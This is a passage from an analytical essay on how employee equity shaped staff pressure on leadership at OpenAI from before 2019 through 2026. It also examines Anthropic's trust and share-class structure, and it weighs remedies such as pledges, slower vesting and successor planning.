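Companies could also pay staff more in cash and less in equity. OpenAI's typical grant of $2 million over four years is worth $500,000 a year, or $385 million a year for 770 people. That was about 30 percent of the company's annual revenue in the autumn of 2023, on top of salaries and very large computing costs. The chapter suggests that companies could raise the cash by selling special bonds. Investors would accept a low return, and the bonds would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, diluting the other shareholders. It would be hard to find enough investors willing to buy the bonds. Someone would also have to decide when the founders had abandoned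 the mission, and OpenAI's staff and directors disagreed about that in November.

In *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), the law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund are more optimistic about doing without equity. They argue that a strong purpose can motivate a nonprofit's employees in place of stock, and that performance pay may weaken this motivation. Employees can even hold the organisation to its purpose if it is clear and specific. OpenAI's purpose of benefiting humanity was neither clear nor specific. Toner could argue that destroying the company might be consistent with it, and nearly all the staff could cite it as a reason for her to resign.

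## Other episodes of staff pressure, before and after 2023

If equity pushes staff towards commercial ends, employees who own a lot of it should favour growth more often than employees who own little or none. November 2023 is a poor test of this, because almost everyone at OpenAI owned some equity and almost everyone signed the letter. Other episodes allow a rough comparison, because employees also pressured their leaders before they owned any equity and after their stakes were worth far more than in 2023.

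### Before staff owned equity

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dropped one of their early plans when employees talked of quitting. OpenAI did not create equity for staff until 2019, so these employees stood to lose only their salaries. The leaders presumably gave in anyway because OpenAI would have been worth little without its researchers.

The episode supports the view that staff had power over OpenAI because of their skills. It is weaker evidence about how equity affects people's aims. The account also appeared years later, and the leaders may have had other reasons to drop the plan.

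Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, described another early clash in his testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. According to The American Bazaar, he recalled a February 2018 meeting at which Musk told 50 to 60 employees that Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. Musk seemed determined to build AGI quickly because he feared that someone else would build it first and misuse it. Achiam called this approach unsafe and "reckless", and Musk called him a jackass. Colleagues later gave Achiam a trophy with a golden jackass and the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

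Achiam had no equity in 2018, but by the time he told this story in court, he confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million. Musk's lawyers raised it in cross-examination, presumably to make the jury doubt a witness with a financial interest in helping the company. His stake is a fair reason for caution, but dozens of people attended the meeting and could have contradicted him.

### The exit agreements of 2024

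In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Employees normally keep vested equity when they leave, whatever they later say about their employer.

Suppose two researchers had resigned that spring with the same worries about safety, one with no vested units and the other with $5.9 million of them. Refusing to sign would have cost the first nothing but put the second's whole $5.9 million at risk. The second might have stayed silent to protect that equity without caring at all about OpenAI's profits. Because the company could keep the equity of people who spoke out, the terms could silence even those who thought OpenAI had become too commercial.

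OpenAI dropped the terms the same month, after current and former staff objected. Their success is hard to count as evidence for or against the theory that equity makes staff more commercial, because employees would have opposed the agreements whether they wanted critics to speak freely or only wanted to be sure of keeping their units.

Altman's role remained in dispute. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a court that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was. Markov concluded that Altman was probably also lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, the company's published statement of principles.

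### Twelve former employees in court

Markov's declaration was part of an attempt by twelve former employees to take part in Musk's lawsuit. In April 2025 they asked the judge to accept an amicus brief, which lets people outside a case offer the court information or arguments (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was only turning its existing for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

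Markov told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. This is the clearest case of someone with a substantial stake acting against their own financial interest. But his interests may have been more mixed than he suggested, because he was working at Anthropic by then, and any equity he held there might have gained value from a setback to its main rival.

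Markov was also unlikely to change the result of the case by himself. Suppose, using invented figures, that he held $5 million of OpenAI equity, that a Musk victory would have halved its value, and that his participation raised Musk's chances of winning by 0.1 percentage points. His expected cost would then be $5 million × 0.5 × 0.001, or $2,500. By the same reasoning, a signature on the November letter was worth only a few hundred dollars to most employees. One person rarely affects the outcome much, so equity is a weak reason to join a campaign or stay out of it. Markov probably risked more by publicly calling a powerful chief executive "a person of low integrity".

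Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety, alignment or policy, so they were not typical of OpenAI's former staff. Goldman's list includes Rosemary Campbell, who is almost certainly the Rosie Campbell who signed the November letter to keep her colleagues from moving to Microsoft. She helped bring Altman back in 2023 and opposed his restructuring in 2025. She could have done both for the sake of the mission, so a signature on the November letter was not necessarily a vote for a more commercial OpenAI.

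Former employees could also object more freely than current employees. They had no unvested units to forfeit and did not have to worry about offending a manager at OpenAI, and the company had given up its power to take their vested equity if they criticised it.

### How much more staff now own

When the twelve went to court, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about three and a half times the valuation at which staff had sold shares after Altman's return. By then, staff had begun to turn their paper wealth into cash through several large sales.

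In December 2024 SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of equity from current and former employees at $210 a share, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reports that the roughly 400 people who qualified held $2 billion of eligible stock, an average of about $5 million each. If they had all tried to sell all of it, $400 million would have had no buyer.

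In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of equity at a $500 billion valuation. The amount sold was four times what SoftBank had offered to buy. The Decoder reported that the sale made roughly 75 people multimillionaires. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in 2026.

The table follows the early-2023 recruit's $2 million grant, assuming the recruit never sold and each unit's value rose in line with the company's valuation.

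| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | Value of the grant, ignoring dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $29 billion | $2 million |
| November 2023 | $86 billion | $5.9 million |
| December 2024 | $157 billion | $10.8 million |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $34.5 million |
| 2026 | $852 billion | $58.8 million |

The later figures are much too high for a real employee, because OpenAI issued a lot of new equity to investors and recruits, which reduced everyone else's share. But even a third of the last figure would be more than three times what the grant was worth when the board fired Altman. Achiam's "more than $10 million" is a minimum, and he had been at OpenAI since at least early 2018, so his stake could be far larger.

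The October 2025 recapitalisation also removed the cap on what staff could earn from their equity. Under the new ownership shares, a $100 billion rise in OpenAI's value adds $26 billion to the nonprofit's stake and $47 billion to the stakes of employees and investors other than Microsoft. Under the old design, the nonprofit would have received all further profits once everyone had reached their caps.

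Staff therefore have more to gain than before if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, and the nonprofit has less to gain. But the nonprofit also has more reason to care about the share price. During the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer put the nonprofit's stake at about $200 billion. That is between 23 and 24 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, so newer investors had probably diluted the stake slightly. If the directors delayed a product for safety reasons and the valuation fell by 5 percent, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion that it could have spent on its mission. Directors would have to weigh that loss even if they owned no stock.

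### The super PAC dispute of 2026

In 2026, some of the staff objected to OpenAI's president supporting politicians who would leave the company alone, even though employees' large equity stakes gave them more reason than ever to welcome such politicians.

Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress, and the group had announced that they would give another $25 million in 2026. Super PACs are American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Employees criticised the first gift as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity.

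In May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one employee described the meeting as tense. Staff had reason to be suspicious, because one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". OpenAI denies that it funds or directs the group.

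According to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon gave employees a preview on 1 June of a post stating that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. The company published it the same day. Ten days later Brockman wrote to staff that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, but The New York Times obtained the message and reported it at the end of September.

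*OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported that by July, seven employees had given more than $215,000, an average of about $31,000 each, to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for leading AI companies. Their combined donations were less than 1 percent of what Brockman and his wife had given to Leading the Future.

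Tighter rules would probably make OpenAI's stock less valuable, at least in the short run, so these employees seem to have put their view of safety ahead of their finances. The sacrifice was modest for anyone with a stake like Achiam's, since $31,000 is 0.3 percent of $10 million. Their equity may even have made it easier to dissent, because someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth of stock takes less financial risk by making political donations, annoying the company's president or looking for another job.

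Staff may not have forced Brockman to change course. Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but it had an interest in claiming a victory. The super PAC had expected the second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, so the money was already late when employees confronted Lehane. Brockman also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the super PAC's spending. He may have had doubts anyway, though his message to staff suggests that their discomfort mattered to him.

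He didn't give up much either. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The staff's request required almost no sacrifice from OpenAI, which did not have to change a product, forgo any revenue or replace a leader. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they would have won a dispute over the company's profits.

### How far to trust the comparison

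The early objectors, Markov and the seven donors show that employees with equity do not always take the commercial side. Equity may still make most employees more likely to do so, and the number of people who acted in each case fits that weaker claim fairly well.

| Episode | People who acted | Likely effect of success on their equity |
|---|---|---|
| Early plan dropped | Employees, number not reported | They had none |
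| November letter, 2023 | 747 of about 770 employees | Higher value |
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Current and former employees, number not reported | Safer ownership |
| Court brief, 2025 | 12 former employees | Lower value |
| Super PAC, 2026 | 7 donors, and other critics | Slightly lower value |

Nearly the whole workforce took part when success would protect their equity, but only small groups are known to have acted when success might reduce its value. Money is one possible reason. But the November letter was also easy to sign, and it responded to an emergency in which people feared for their jobs and colleagues. Far fewer people would join a lawsuit or donate $31,000 to a super PAC, regardless of how much equity they held. A fair test of whether money was the reason would need a dispute in which employees could take the less profitable side as easily as they signed the November letter.

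Press coverage may also exaggerate how often staff with equity oppose commercial aims, because agreement is rarely news. Suppose that staff took the commercial side in 90 disputes and opposed it in 10. If journalists reported all 10 rebellions but only 9 of the 90 cases in which staff went along with their leaders, anyone counting the published cases would conclude that staff opposed commercial aims about half the time, when the true figure was 10 percent.

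The cases also come from a single company and aren't independent of each other, since Campbell and Brockman each appear in two of them. OpenAI changed in many ways besides how much its staff owned, growing from a few dozen researchers into a business with thousands of employees in sales, engineering and other jobs. People who joined for the money after 2023 may have differed from those who joined a small nonprofit in 2016, so a change in attitudes could reflect whom OpenAI hired rather than how equity affected them.

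Cases from other companies could suggest the opposite. In 2018 thousands of Google employees, many of whom owned the company's stock, protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. The dispute never threatened Google's survival, and one contract hardly affected its share price. Equity may discourage staff from opposing their company only when the dispute threatens a large part of its value, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. This explanation fits every case here, but so do several others, and half a dozen episodes are too few to choose between them.

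### Anthropic's trust and its staff

Anthropic has the same combination that caused trouble at OpenAI, where people with no financial interest had control and staff owned large stakes. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and others founded it after leaving OpenAI, and in October 2026 it applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the directors, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the share sale, describes the company as having a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

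The company has five classes of stock, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9 percent in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent on general matters | No |
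| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's co-founders have far more votes than their financial stake would give them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares in a company fund amount to about 5 percent of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 percent, and the seven together about 10 percent. Their single Class F share keeps its 50.1 percent of the vote no matter how many of their other shares they give away. It disappears only when fewer than three of the founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days.

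The founders cannot use these votes to remove directors the trust has chosen, because only the trust can remove them, through its Class T share. As *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

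The trust has been slow to use its main power, appointing directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority of the board. One of those directors resigned in May. By early October the trust had not replaced him, according to loops, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. OpenAI's board was also split three to three, between outsiders and insiders, just before it fired Altman. At Anthropic the chief executive could break a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote.

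One of the trust's five seats was also empty in October. Its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members were Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor staff can ordinarily vote them out.

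Anthropic designed the trust to insulate its trustees from any financial interest in the company. In the prospectus, the phrase "financially disinterested" describes the trustees and not the directors they choose, so such a director could own Anthropic stock without contradicting it. OpenAI's 2019 rule was stricter because it limited financial stakes among the directors themselves.

The trust could also lose its power. In 2023 its terms could be amended in three ways, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to choose most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against them. The required majority was to grow over time, as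 Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

In early October 2026, before Anthropic filed its prospectus, outsiders could not easily tell how this failsafe worked. loops found no provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The new employee shares may have changed the balance again. In September 2026 Anthropic was planning to give employees a class of stock that would break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Popular AI reports that the employees' votes cover specified protections. Mowshowitz concluded after reading the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" could overrule the trust.

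If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff exercised by threatening to leave. If the directors chosen by the trust dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not reverse the decision alone, but they could ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. Employees could do this without resigning or finding another employer willing to take them all. They would vote with shares that have no financial value, but many would also own ordinary stock that might fall sharply during the dispute.

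A vote would have some advantages over an open letter. Employees could reject the proposal and keep their jobs, and a secret ballot would let them do so without their colleagues knowing. The directors would also have some time to explain themselves before the votes were counted. But a disinterested trust that needs the support of employees with large stakes is a weaker safeguard than one that can act alone. It would protect the mission only as long as the staff were willing to give up money for it, or trusted the trustees more than they trusted the founders.

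A vote would not take away the staff's power to leave, either. Amazon and Google both own stock in Anthropic, as Microsoft did in OpenAI, and each is large enough to offer jobs to everyone who resigned.

### Proposed remedies

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If a founder has 240 million shares, every $1 rise in the share price adds $240 million to the holding, of which the founder would keep $48 million and give away $192 million. This greatly reduces the personal gain, but not the reason to want a higher price. A founder who plans to give the money to worthy causes may even feel better about pursuing it. The pledges also cover only seven people, while a staff revolt depends on hundreds.

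Pledges by ordinary staff would make money matter less in a crisis, which could strengthen support for either Altman or the board. In the earlier model, an employee had $3 million in units, would give up $900,000 to keep working with Altman's team, and expected Microsoft to replace a fifth of the units. That employee would leave once the chance of a collapse passed 50 percent. If they had pledged 80 percent of the units and cared only about the rest, they would have at most $600,000 to lose by leaving, so they would follow Altman however small the chance of a collapse. The same pledge would make an employee who was equally devoted to the nonprofit's mission more willing to support the board.

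Companies could also make equity vest more slowly. Two years into a four-year schedule, an employee with a $5.9 million grant has about $3 million unvested. On an eight-year schedule, the figure would be $4.4 million, so the employee would lose more by resigning and a rival would have to pay more to hire them. This would discourage people from leaving one at a time, but it would do less to prevent a mass departure to a company the size of Microsoft, which was preparing to hire OpenAI's staff even though replacing their equity would have cost an estimated $25 billion.

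Slower vesting would also keep employees dependent on the company's valuation for longer and give managers more unvested equity to use against critics. OpenAI's exit agreements showed that this kind of power can be abused. Recruits also dislike slower vesting, and OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025 by dropping its one-year wait for vesting to begin.

A more promising idea is to put staff equity in a trust that sells some of it every year and invests the proceeds elsewhere. If the trust had already sold 70 percent of an employee's $3 million, only $900,000 would depend on the company's survival. Regular sales would also prevent a situation like the one in November 2023, when the board fired Altman a few weeks before the deadline for a large sale. But staff with less to lose from a collapse would also find it easier to leave, and whoever voted the trust's unsold shares would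 become powerful in any dispute over control.

A stock market listing has some of the same benefits, because employees can sell shares gradually without waiting for a tender offer. The drawback for the board is that employees would see the loss from a decision like Altman's firing within minutes, while they were still deciding whether to support it. OpenAI's staff had to guess from news reports what the firing had done to the value of their units.

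None of these changes to equity would have given OpenAI's directors a chief executive whom the staff would accept, which they most lacked in November 2023. Preparing Mira Murati or someone else to succeed Altman would have addressed this directly. The directors could also have asked Thrive to commit to the share sale regardless of who was chief executive. Thrive might have wanted a lower price in return, but employees would have had less reason to think that their money depended on Altman.

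Preparing to replace a chief executive is risky because the chief executive can hear of the plan and act first, as Sutskever feared. It is also harder at a company whose founders are close. At Anthropic, the chief executive's sister, Daniela Amodei, is president and chairs the board, and both siblings belong to the small group that controls most of the shareholder vote. Boards can reduce the risk of alerting the chief executive by routinely choosing an emergency successor every year, since any company needs one in case its chief executive falls ill. The chief executive would then know that a successor had been chosen but would have no reason to think that the directors were about to appoint that person.
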